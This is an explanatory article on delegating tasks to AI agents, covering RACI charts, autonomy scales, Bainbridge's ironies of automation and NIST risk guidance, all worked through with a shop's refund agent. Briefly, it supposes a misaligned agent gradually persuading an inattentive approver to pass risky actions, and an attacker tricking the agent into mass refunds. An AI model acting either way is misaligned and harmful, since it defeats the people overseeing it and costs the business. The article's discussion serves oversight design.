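# Frameworks for delegating tasks from people to AI systems

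## Delegation, autonomy levels and RACI charts: the basic terms

A delegation framework is a method for deciding which tasks an organisation hands to an AI system, how closely people supervise the system while it works, and which person answers for the result. Organisations need such methods because AI agents carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and taking actions, whereas earlier software mostly answered questions or followed a fixed script.

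A customer of an online shop might write that a €60 kettle arrived cracked and ask for the money back. An AI agent could read the message, look up the order, check the complaint against the shop's refund policy, send the payment and write a reply. Before using an agent this way, the shop has to decide whether the agent should do the task at all, how independently it should work (for example, whether it drafts a refund for a clerk to send or sends the money itself), and who answers for a wrong refund.

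A tribunal has already considered a version of the last question. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, booked a flight with Air Canada. The chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that customers could claim the bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later told Moffatt that they could not. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member replied that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission", in a passage that Mondaq reproduces. Air Canada lost. Business Law Today puts the damages at about 650 Canadian dollars, for failing to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and notes that this was not a court decision. The case was small, and the chatbot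 only gave advice. The ruling made the airline liable but did not settle which person inside the company should have been watching the chatbot.

### Delegation and activation

Delegation means giving another party a task and some authority to carry it out, while someone remains answerable for the result. For example, a shop delegates a refund to an AI agent when it gives the agent both the job and access to the payment system.

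Not everyone accepts the last part of that definition. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, define intelligent delegation as "a sequence of decisions involving task allocation" that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. Their framework covers both people and AI systems, on either side of the delegation. Transferring accountability makes sense in some of these cases. For example, a shop that hires an outside firm to run its refunds can make that firm accountable by contract. If the shop gives the task to its own software, there is no other person or firm to take over the accountability.

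Vincenzo Calderonio, a researcher in legal informatics, doubts that handing a task to software is delegation in the full sense. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) describes an imaginary car factory that runs by itself once a worker presses a button. One day the robots find a part missing and improvise a substitute, so the finished car differs from the blueprint. Calderonio thinks the robots did not decide to do this, because pressing the button was activation, which triggers a system that cannot run without an outside command. Delegation transfers a function to someone who is expected to accept it, and a program cannot accept or decline. One objection is that people also respond to triggers, such as an alarm clock. Calderonio answers that a sleeper can hear the alarm and stay in bed. Another objection is that a programmer could add code that refuses instructions at random. Calderonio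 replies that the refusal would then be the programmer's.

Using acceptance as the test puts a card terminal in the same class as an agent that judges whether a hairline crack counts as transit damage, and a shop has good reason to treat these differently. Discretion is a more practical dividing line, and Tomašev and colleagues draw a similar one when they set aside tasks simple enough for a system subroutine. A shop delegates when it lets an agent decide whether the policy covers a complaint, whereas a clerk who decides on a refund and then clicks "pay" has only activated the payment software, because the clerk made every choice that mattered.

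It is also harder to tell who started the agent here than in the factory, because a customer's email triggers each run and the last employee to press anything may have done so months ago. But Calderonio's conclusion about people still applies. Calderonio holds that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person chose to activate it and could foresee that it might err. Whoever connected the agent to the shop's inbox also had a choice and could foresee mistakes, though less was at stake.

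### Performing a task, having authority over it and answering for it

In a one-person shop, the owner decides on a refund, has the means to pay it and takes the blame if it was a mistake. Delegation separates performing the task, having authority over it and being accountable for it. Authority is the permission and practical means to decide and act, such as a login to the payment system, a spending limit or the right to say no. Accountability is the duty to answer for the outcome. The word "responsible" causes confusion because in a RACI chart it refers to whoever does the work, while in the Air Canada ruling and Calderonio's paper it refers to whoever answers for the outcome.

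*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka, 2021) compares several definitions of accountability. In the political scientist Staffan Lindberg's definition, an agent must account for a given area to a principal, who has the right to demand information and justification and to impose a sanction if none comes. Mark Bovens defines accountability as an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Lindberg's principal may demand an account at any time, whereas Bovens expects the actor to report regularly. For the shop, Lindberg's definition calls for a refund log that someone can search when a complaint comes in, and Bovens's calls for a regular report and a person who reads it.

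An AI agent could supply much of this. It can keep a log, and it can produce an explanation of why it paid for the kettle. The sanction is where it fails. Kacianka and Pretschner (2018), in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, observe that machines "feel neither remorse nor pain", and so they look for the person or company behind the machine. In the part of their model that formalises RACI, a person or company is accountable for an event if it meets two conditions with respect to the component that caused the event:

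- it knows about the component's behaviour, because it holds some record or observation of it;
- it has some action available that would correct that behaviour.

Their example is based on the fatal crash of a self-driving Uber car. They assume the safety driver could always have stopped the car, which Uber had programmed and configured, so both the driver and Uber might be responsible.

The two conditions are also a good test for the refund task. Suppose the shop names its support manager as the accountable person, meaning the one human who answers for the outcome, whoever or whatever performed the task. A manager who never sees the log and cannot lower the agent's spending limit meets neither condition and will only take the blame. *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, an undated guide for managers by Smith and Erwin, includes a similar rule: "Authority must accompany accountability".

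### Two meanings of "staged"

"Staged" delegation to AI may mean that the organisation goes through a series of steps, or that the system has one of several levels of autonomy.

Steps are stages in the process of deciding and supervising. For refunds, the shop might first assess what a wrong payment would cost, then choose how independently the agent works, name the accountable person, start the agent, monitor it and revisit the arrangement after a few months. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "sequence of decisions" made up of steps in this sense. They would have a delegator weigh several task properties, including reversibility and verifiability, which is how easily and reliably someone can check the result. They count a financial trade or an email to an outsider as irreversible, and a draft email as reversible. For the kettle refund, checking that the order exists is easy, checking that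 the kettle really arrived cracked is harder, and money once sent may be difficult to get back.

An autonomy level describes how independently the system may act on the task, from drafting for a person to acting without prior approval. Such scales date back to undersea teleoperation in the 1970s. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts a company's own agents into risk tiers, has adopted that scale. In the refund example, the user is the shop's clerk, not the customer.

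| Level | The user's role | The refund task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk handles the complaint and calls on the agent to find the order or suggest wording |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan; the clerk edits it, keeps the judgement about the damage, and can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the case and asks the clerk for advice; the clerk can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
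| 4 | Approver | The agent settles cases alone and stops for approval only where the shop has specified a risk, such as refunds above €100 |
| 5 | Observer | The agent settles every case and the clerk can only watch |

The stop at level 4 is a gate, a point at which a person must approve, or may reverse, an AI system's action. Level 5 has no gate. It also falls short of what is usually meant by human oversight, which includes being able to correct, override or stop the system as well as monitor it.

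Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a choice, separate from its capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, while a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. They also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do with its tools. An agent that can refund at most €20 but never has to ask anyone has narrow authority and high autonomy. If it can refund any amount but needs a clerk's approval each time, it has broad authority and low autonomy. A cautious shop can adjust the refund limit or the approval requirement.

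Level numbers mean little without the name of the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), an overview of the field, distinguishes scales based on the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role. In one scale based on the agent's role, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. In Feng's scale, the same two words appear in the opposite order because they describe the human.

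Choosing the autonomy level is one of the steps in delegating a task, but "stage" could mean either a step or a level. A manager who hears that the refund agent has "reached stage four" cannot tell whether the shop has reached the step of setting up monitoring or the agent now pays most customers without asking, which calls for much more care.

### How to read a RACI chart

A RACI chart is a table that records who does a task and who answers for it. UCSF's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, puts the tasks down the left side and the job titles across the top. Each cell holds a letter or stays blank, and Smith and Erwin define the letters as follows:

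- **R, responsible:** does the work. Several people can share an R, though UCSF discourages it.
- **A, accountable:** ultimately answers for the task, and can say yes or no to it.
- **C, consulted:** gives input before the decision, in a two-way exchange.
- **I, informed:** hears about the decision afterwards, one way.

Here is a chart for refunds in a shop that has no AI agent:

| Task | Support clerk | Support manager | Payments clerk | Finance manager |
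|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the complaint against the order | R | A | | |
| Decide refunds up to €100 | R | A | | |
| Decide refunds above €100 | R | A | | C |
| Pay the refund | I | | R | A |
| Review the month's refunds for errors | C | R | I | A |

In the third row, the support clerk decides whether to grant a large refund after asking the finance manager, and the support manager answers for the decision. If the shop refunds €150 to someone who never bought anything, the support manager answers for that mistake. If the decision was right but the payments clerk typed €1,500, the mistake belongs to the fourth row and the finance manager answers for it.

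Every row has exactly one A, which Smith and Erwin call the first rule of RACI charting. The University of Washington's *RACI Instructions* (2024) list the faults to look for: a row with no R has nobody to do the work, a row with no A has nobody to answer for it, and a row with several As has too many people answering for it. Reading down the columns also helps, because a person who holds every A may become a bottleneck. The columns should name roles, so that the chart stays valid if the people change, but the shop then also has to know who holds each role on the day something goes wrong.

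The technique comes from the management of human teams. Gilmore and Nelson, in *Responsibility Charting in Corrections*, trace the format to an article on the "linear responsibility chart" by Alfred Larke, and its use as a group exercise to later writers on organisations, including Robert Melcher in 1967. Their case study is the Michigan Department of Corrections, which split its field services into three regions in October 1976. Staff listed 35 kinds of decision and voted individually on who held which letter before discussing them. On leases, nine people gave the regional administrator an A and seven gave a C. Ten wanted approval from the central office, although the reorganisation was meant to take such decisions away from it. After discussion, the group agreed that the area manager would do the work and the regional administrator would approve it. The discussion seems to have been much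 more useful than the finished table.

In that version the A stood for "approve", and accountability was split between the A and the R. The approver answered for bad decisions, while the person with the R answered for failures to act and for bad recommendations that others followed. In the shop example, the clerk would answer for a complaint that sat unread for a month, and the manager would answer for approving a wrong refund. Under the later rule, the one person with the A answers for both. The change matters once an AI system does the work, because a clerk who approves payments at a gate holds an A in the old sense but not necessarily in the new one.

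A RACI chart also leaves out the second of the shop's three questions, which concerns autonomy. The row for refunds up to €100 looks the same whether the manager reviews each case before the money goes out or only skims a year-end summary, so the shop has to record the level of autonomy elsewhere. People also disagree about whether an AI agent can hold any of the RACI roles.

### Standards, guidance, proposals and practitioners' models

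Documents that give advice on delegation vary widely in authority. A published standard is a text that a standards body has formally adopted, usually after a committee of interested parties has agreed on it. IEEE, a professional association for engineers, issues many. Following a standard is normally optional unless a law or contract requires it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites the SAE J3016 levels of driving automation as a scale that became a basis for both regulation and industry practice.

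There is no penalty for ignoring voluntary government guidance, even though it carries an agency's name. The best-known American source is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Not everything it publishes is a standard, though its name leads people to assume so.

The DeepMind framework and Feng's scale are research proposals, with only their arguments and evidence to support them. Feng and colleagues describe the scale's scenarios as illustrations, not as the best way to build an agent. Another framework adopted the scale a year later, which shows that other people find it convenient but is not evidence that shops using it send fewer wrong refunds.

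Practitioners' models, such as RACI, come from working experience. Kacianka says these tools do not build on a sophisticated body of scientific literature, but takes them seriously because they let people in an organisation spell out who they think is accountable for what.

A document's formal status is a poor guide to its usefulness. A standard can be too general to help a shop set its refund limit, while a practitioner's checklist may give a limit in one line. None of these documents decides a legal claim by itself. The tribunal in Moffatt's case considered whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care. A company that had followed a recognised standard might have found it easier to show reasonable care, but it would still have had to explain why its chatbot was wrong.

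## Stages and levels of automation, from 1978 to AI agents

Most autonomy scales for AI agents descend from a table in a 1978 report about underwater vehicles. In the 1970s divers were reaching depths at which the work became too dangerous, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do it alone. Instead, a person on the surface could control a vehicle with cameras and a mechanical arm, with some help from a computer. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how a person's control of such vehicles changes with the degree of automation. Its table lists ten ways of dividing a decision between the person and the computer.

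The wording that people usually quote comes from a paper of 2000, and MITRE's *Lessons lost automation in aviation definition of automation* reproduces it. Here is a simplified version, with the refund for the cracked kettle alongside:

| Level | What the computer does | The refund task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The clerk handles the complaint alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The agent lists everything the policy allows |
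| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The agent offers a refund or a replacement |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The agent recommends a refund |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | The agent pays once the clerk clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The agent pays at 5 pm unless the clerk objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The agent pays and sends the clerk a note |
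| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The agent pays, and the clerk has to look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The agent pays and reports only what it finds unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The agent pays and nobody hears about it |

The move from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks, because a level 6 agent pays even if the clerk is at lunch, whereas a level 5 agent would wait. Levels 7 to 9 change only what the clerk finds out. This doesn't affect the customer, but it matters for accountability. Kacianka and Pretschner's test requires the accountable person to hold some record of the system's behaviour, and at level 9 the system chooses which records that person sees.

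The 1978 table had one column for the human's functions and another for the computer's, with arrows between them. The later version lists only what the computer does, and critics of levels came to dislike this focus on the computer.

### Four functions, each with its own level

A single number has to cover very different kinds of work. A refund agent might be excellent at finding the order and poor at judging a photo of a crack. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four functions and gave each its own level:

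- acquiring information, such as the email, the order, the photos and the policy;
- analysing it, for example to work out whether the kettle cracked in transit;
- selecting a decision, such as a refund, a replacement or a refusal;
- carrying out the decision by sending the money and the reply.

The ten levels above apply to decision selection, while the other functions have a looser scale from low to high. The model was published in an IEEE journal but is not an IEEE standard. HAIF, a recent model for project teams, extends this model with its own tiers. Some later authors call the four functions "stages", which adds another meaning to that word.

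The procedure for choosing levels starts with the people who will work with the system, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A designer picks a trial level for each function and considers how it would affect those people's mental workload and awareness of the situation, and whether it would lead to complacency (failing to check a system that is usually right) or loss of skill. After adjusting the levels, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, then adjusts the levels again.

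Suppose the shop starts by fully automating all four functions. This is attractive because it leaves the clerk with almost no work. But the clerk no longer sees the complaints, and so won't notice if eleven kettles delivered by one courier arrive cracked in the same week. If the shop adds an approval click, the clerk will probably stop opening the photos after a long run of correct recommendations. After a year of clicking, the clerk may not remember how the policy treats a kettle that the customer used once before complaining. These are reasons to give the choice back to the clerk and leave the agent the searching and typing, which teach the clerk little.

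Then the shop considers reliability and cost, which again favour automating the search for the order but not the judgement about the crack. A reasonable profile for the kettle would be:

| Function | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High | The agent fetches the order, photos and policy unprompted |
| Analysing information | Medium | The agent sets out the evidence for and against transit damage, next to the photos |
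| Selecting a decision | Low (3 of 10) | The agent offers a refund or a replacement, and the clerk chooses |
| Carrying it out | High | The agent pays and writes the reply as soon as the clerk has chosen |

A shop that sells €4 phone cases could follow the same steps and sensibly also let the agent decide, because a wrong refund would cost less than the clerk's time.

Parasuraman and colleagues describe their model as an "objective basis" for such choices, which seems too strong. Workload usually improves as awareness gets worse, and the procedure has no fixed weights for trading one against the other, so two careful managers could follow it and end up with different profiles. The procedure would still have both managers consider the clerk before buying the software.

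### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry about lost skill is older than the 2000 model. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued in 1983 that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes her on two ironies in this attitude: the designer's own errors can be a major source of operating problems, and the operator still has to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary set of tasks with little support.

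That mostly means watching the system and taking over if it fails. Taking over requires manual control skills, which fade without use. An experienced plant operator moves the output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After months of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one.

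Yet takeovers require more skill than normal operation because they happen when something has already gone wrong, according to *Ironies of automation* (2020), a summary of Bainbridge's paper. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling. It also quotes Bainbridge's best-known line: "automation can make the difficult parts of the human operator's task more difficult".

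Plant operators need cognitive skills to diagnose faults, as well as manual skills. Handling refunds takes no manual skill, but the argument about cognitive skills carries over fairly well. If the agent settles every ordinary claim for a cracked kettle, the clerk sees only suspected fraud, injuries and furious customers, without the hundreds of easy cases from which earlier clerks could learn what an honest complaint looks like. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training, not less. A shop that plans to pay for its agent by replacing experienced clerks with cheaper ones should probably recalculate its costs.

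### Experiments on automation that fails

By 2014 there were enough experiments to test part of Bainbridge's argument. A meta-analysis in *Human Factors* that year pooled 18 of them, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if automation had a higher level within a function or extended to later functions. For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by results, then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 (results always got worse with more automation) to +1 (results always got better).

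| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| How heavy people found the workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people performed better when it worked and worse when it failed. The results for workload and awareness were only borderline significant, and individual experiments differed a good deal.

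The analysts also looked at six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that helped to choose the action. For these, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. They concluded that people are much more vulnerable to failures once they stop choosing actions themselves, and recommended keeping them involved in decisions wherever a takeover would matter. The kettle profile follows that advice. However, only two of the six experiments had measured performance after a breakdown, so the correlation is less reliable than it looks.

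Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the results apply to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. They looked at those four separately and added their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full-scope simulator. The pattern mostly disappeared. With more automation, airline pilots did better, air traffic controllers showed no effect, and one of two groups of military personnel did worse while the other did not change. The nuclear operators performed the same at every level, but their awareness of the situation improved with more automation.

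This is a good reason not to apply −0.34 to control rooms. But it is weak evidence that professionals take over smoothly, because only the experiment with air traffic controllers reported performance after a breakdown. Research on cars is also inconclusive. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings on drivers' workload and on how often they look away from the road. A shop should treat the warning about takeovers as plausible and test it on its own clerks, for example by switching the agent off for an afternoon.

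### The dispute over levels

Some critics think levels describe the wrong thing. For *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many studies of autonomy levels that the Department of Defense had funded. It called the levels "counter-productive" and recommended that the department abandon them. The task force argued that levels draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. It also argued that they suggest a vehicle runs at one level for a whole mission, when some functions may need a person while others run alone.

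The 2000 model already answers part of this, since a profile can put one function at a high level next to another at a low one. A fixed profile still does not cover changes over time. The task force proposed that designers examine a system from three views:

- the people at different ranks, from the operator of one vehicle to the mission commander;
- the phases of the mission;
- the trade-offs, for example that a system tuned for well-understood situations gives more precise results in them but becomes brittle elsewhere.

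For refunds, this would mean considering the finance manager as well as the clerk, and the week after a product recall as well as a normal week.

Coactive design, a method from the roboticist Matthew Johnson and colleagues, starts from the ways in which people and machines depend on each other. Its main tool is a table with the parts of a task down the side and the team members across the top. Each member appears both as a possible performer and as a possible helper. The designer marks whether a performer could do that part reliably, unreliably, only with help or not at all, and whether a helper's support is necessary, merely useful or impossible. A simplified version for the kettle might be:

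| Part of the task | If the agent does it | What the clerk could add | If the clerk does it | What the agent could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the order | Reliable | Nothing | Reliable but slow | Speed |
| Judge the damage | Makes some mistakes | A second look at the photo | Makes some mistakes | Similar past claims |
| Phone the courier | Cannot do it | Nothing | Reliable | A list of questions |

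The second row shows that the clerk can improve the agent's judgement, but only if the screen shows the photo the agent relied on and the clerk has some way to correct that judgement. A level number leaves this out. Johnson and colleagues want designers to derive such requirements from the table, so that each party can observe, predict and direct the other where it needs to. Filling in the table takes more work than picking a number from one to ten, which takes a minute, because a real refund process would have dozens of rows.

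In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that automation can increase without reducing human control, and calls for designs with high levels of both. For example, an AI agent could do all the work of issuing refunds while a clerk sets its limits, sees each case and can cancel any payment within a day.

Some industries have tried levels of automation and dropped them. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration about airlines that began with a strict policy of defined levels. Several gave it up after some experience, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that cannot be ranked on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful.

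The car industry, by contrast, uses the SAE J3016 standard, which has six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). As the forecasting group IFTF paraphrases them, a level 2 car handles some specific tasks while the human stays in control of everything, and a level 3 car drives itself but needs human oversight and an occasional full takeover. Level 3 is very close to the situation Bainbridge warned about. Jamieson and Skraaning also point out that the 2016 version leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in how the car moves.

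Defenders of levels accept much of the criticism. A special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* opened with a critique by David Kaber of North Carolina State University, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Kaber accepts that the experiments are inconsistent, but Jamieson and Skraaning report that he finds levels useful, wants finer-grained ones, and would keep them until researchers can offer designers something better. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replies that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that researchers have had some 65 years to make levels predict human performance, and that the lack of a replacement doesn't justify keeping a theory that predicts badly.

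The critics have the stronger argument about prediction, but a scale that predicts performance poorly can still be a good way to record a decision. Everyone in the shop needs to know whether the agent pays after the clerk approves or pays unless the clerk objects. The labels "level 5" and "level 6" distinguish the two, provided everyone uses the same table. The scale causes problems when someone treats the number as a safety rating.

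### User roles and autonomy certificates for AI agents

Feng and colleagues address part of the Defense Science Board's complaint by naming the person's role at each of their five levels. To show that the level is a design choice, they describe one agent whose model, tools and request stay the same across levels. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

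At level 1 the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. By level 3 the agent makes the plan and asks the user which literature to explore further. It might also ask what kind of report the user wants. A level 4 agent has already chosen bullet points and asks the user only to confirm. At level 5 the agent completes the report by itself after receiving the request. The user can read its log but can control it only with an emergency switch that shuts everything down.

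Feng and colleagues worry that users at level 4 will approve actions without reviewing them. This is the same complacency described in the 2000 model, but with an added risk that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with the user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They also note that if a user approves everything, a level 4 agent is about as risky as a level 5 one.

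Their scale has no separate levels for the four functions, so the kettle profile, in which the agent does nearly all the work and the clerk makes the choice, could count as level 2 or level 3. The scale also groups agents that always report what they did with agents that only keep a log, although Sheridan and Verplank had separated the two.

Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies issue autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that it operates at a certain level and no higher. A government institute, a non-profit or a company would run private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for a revised version. Changes to the agent or its surroundings could invalidate the certificate. If the refund agent gained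 access to the stock database, for example, its developer would have to apply for renewal, though renewal might be quick for a minor update.

The proposed test starts by running the agent on a set of tasks with no user involved. If it reaches a chosen success rate on all of them, it counts as level 5. Otherwise a user joins, at first only approving or rejecting actions, then helping more each round until the agent passes. The help it needed determines its level. A full test of a level 1 agent would take five rounds, so testers could save money by starting at the level they expect.

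This test fits badly with the idea behind the scale. The least help an agent needs to succeed largely reflects its capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. An agent that pays every claim without asking anyone, and gets a fifth of them wrong, would fail the first round and probably be rated below level 5, although it acts entirely alone. Underrating autonomy is the dangerous kind of error for a certificate that is supposed to cap it. It would be better to count how often the agent takes a consequential action without asking.

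### Responses in 2026

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which uses Feng's scale, calls for more rigorous governance at higher levels. *Defining AI Agents* also covers a scale by Morris and colleagues, who expect higher levels of autonomy to arrive as AI becomes more capable. Despite an apparent contradiction, this view is compatible with that of Feng and colleagues if capability limits which levels are sensible and the developer chooses among them.

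*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets its own levels, separate from permission to take part in an action. At A0 an agent only observes, at A1 it analyses and proposes, at A2 it acts after human approval or an equivalent outside confirmation, and at A3 it acts alone within set bounds. The refund agent could have permission to handle refunds of any size, but work at A3 up to €100 and at A2 above that. An A4 agent can also pass bounded authority to other agents. Neither the 1978 table nor Feng's scale has a level for this kind of delegation, although Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another agent.

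*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) draws on both the 2000 model and coactive design. It lists who performs each activity in a research project and who has authority over the decisions that follow, rather than using a single scale. In its table, for instance, the AI agents of a system called AutoResearchClaw run the research process and may move it forward on their own, but at certain checkpoints a human researcher decides whether it continues.

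Zheng and colleagues add that approval is meaningful only if the person can, in practice, inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and override the recommendation. Otherwise the checkpoint may become a formality, and the person may take the blame for results they had no real way to control. The same applies to a clerk at an approval gate.

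## What NIST guidance says about dividing work between people and AI

An autonomy level describes how a shop has divided work between its clerk and its agent, but the shop still needs a way to choose the level. Several delegation frameworks cite NIST for this. NIST wrote one of the cited documents to protect government computer systems, another to measure how autonomous a robot is, and a third to ask the public for advice. A reader told that a framework is "grounded in NIST" therefore needs to know which document it uses and for what.

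### SP 800-30: rating a risk

Special Publication 800-30, NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, dates from 2012 and deals with the security of information systems, mainly those of US federal agencies. It predates AI agents, but its method suits almost any system that can fail. The method has four parts:

- prepare, by settling the purpose, scope, assumptions and sources of information;
- conduct the assessment;
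- communicate the results to the people who have to decide;
- maintain the assessment by updating it as conditions change.

Most of the work is in the second part. The assessor lists what could go wrong and what could cause it, such as an attacker, an honest mistake or failing software. The assessor then identifies the weaknesses that would let it happen and estimates its likelihood and impact, which together give a level of risk. Likelihood covers both the chance that the event will happen and the chance that it will do harm if it does. For example, if the payment system holds each refund for a day so that a clerk can cancel it, wrong refunds may be common but cost very little.

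NIST offers sample scales with five levels, and a sample table for combining likelihood (down the side) with impact (across the top):

| | Very low impact | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very high likelihood** | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| **High** | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| **Moderate** | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
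| **Low** | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| **Very low** | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

Suppose the shop wants to rate the risk that its agent pays for a kettle that was never cracked. It expects this to happen about 40 times a year, which is high on NIST's sample scale for errors and accidents (10 to 100 times a year). The money leaves at once and rarely comes back, so the chance of harm is also high, and so is the overall likelihood. Forty kettles at €60 cost €2,400 a year, which the shop considers a limited loss, so the impact is low. High likelihood and low impact give a low risk.

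Now suppose an attacker could trick the agent into refunding a whole month of orders. The shop rates the likelihood as low, but the loss would be severe, so the impact is high. The table again gives a low risk. Anyone who chose the autonomy level from that rating alone would treat a risk that could close the shop the same way as the first one, which is only a nuisance. It seems safer to consider the impact separately, and to put a gate on large or repeated refunds despite the "low" rating.

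The top two rows of the table are also identical, so once an error is highly likely, making it more frequent does not change the rating. This is a problem for software that can repeat one mistake a thousand times in a morning. The shop avoided this problem by rating a year's losses together instead of one €60 payment, and NIST allows assessors to combine small risks this way.

After rating the risk, the shop still has to decide whether to delegate. SP 800-30 covers only risk assessment, and NIST leaves it to an organisation's leaders to decide how much risk to accept. Organisations may also change the scales and the table. COMET, a later delegation model with seven steps, uses a simplified version of them.

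### Roles and oversight in the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI systems. Its central part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and roles, "map" covers the setting and what could go wrong in it, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the risks. Each function contains numbered outcomes, and five of these bear directly on delegation:

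| Provision | What NIST wants the organisation to do | What the shop might do |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 2.1 | Document the roles and lines of communication for managing AI risk, and make them clear to everyone | Tell clerks whom to call when the agent misbehaves |
| GOVERN 3.2 | Define and differentiate people's roles in working with AI systems and in overseeing them | Separate the clerk who uses the agent from the manager who checks its record |
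| MAP 3.4 | Define, assess and document how operators become proficient with the system | Have each clerk judge 50 old claims, including some the agent got wrong |
| MAP 3.5 | Define, assess and document the processes for human oversight | Write down how approval works, then test whether it catches errors |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Have a way to override or switch off a system that departs from its intended use, and assign someone to do it | Give the manager on duty a working off switch |

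GOVERN 2.1 concerns roles in managing the risks of AI, so the shop has to establish who tests the agent and who hears about its mistakes. A RACI chart of the refund process would need extra rows to cover this work. None of the five provisions requires a single accountable person. GOVERN 2.3 comes closest, since it makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk, but in most companies that means several people.

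MAP 3.5 requires the shop to assess its oversight as well as describe it. The shop could plant ten false claims among a week's cases and count how many the clerks catch. If they approve nine of the ten, the review hardly works, even if it is well documented. This is the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues warned about, and testing for it would let the shop discover the problem before a fraudster exploits it.

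Appendix C of the framework explains why NIST cares about these roles and describes arrangements that range from fully manual to fully autonomous. An AI system may make the decision itself, defer to a human expert, or give an additional opinion to a person who is deciding. NIST accepts that some systems need no human oversight, such as a model that improves video compression. It gives no test for identifying these systems, though a refund agent is clearly less like a video compression model than a spelling checker is.

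The appendix also warns that a person and an AI system can do worse together than either would alone. In judgements based on perception, the AI can amplify human bias. Judging a crack from a photo is one such task. If past clerks were too suspicious of customers who sent blurry pictures, an agent that learned from their decisions might recommend refusal, and a current clerk who shares that suspicion would feel confirmed in it. NIST adds that a well-organised team can do better than either member. It presents all this as an area for further research, so Appendix C does not prove that human review improves decisions.

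NIST's companion Playbook suggests practical actions for each outcome. The Playbook is also voluntary, and users can choose the suggestions that suit them.

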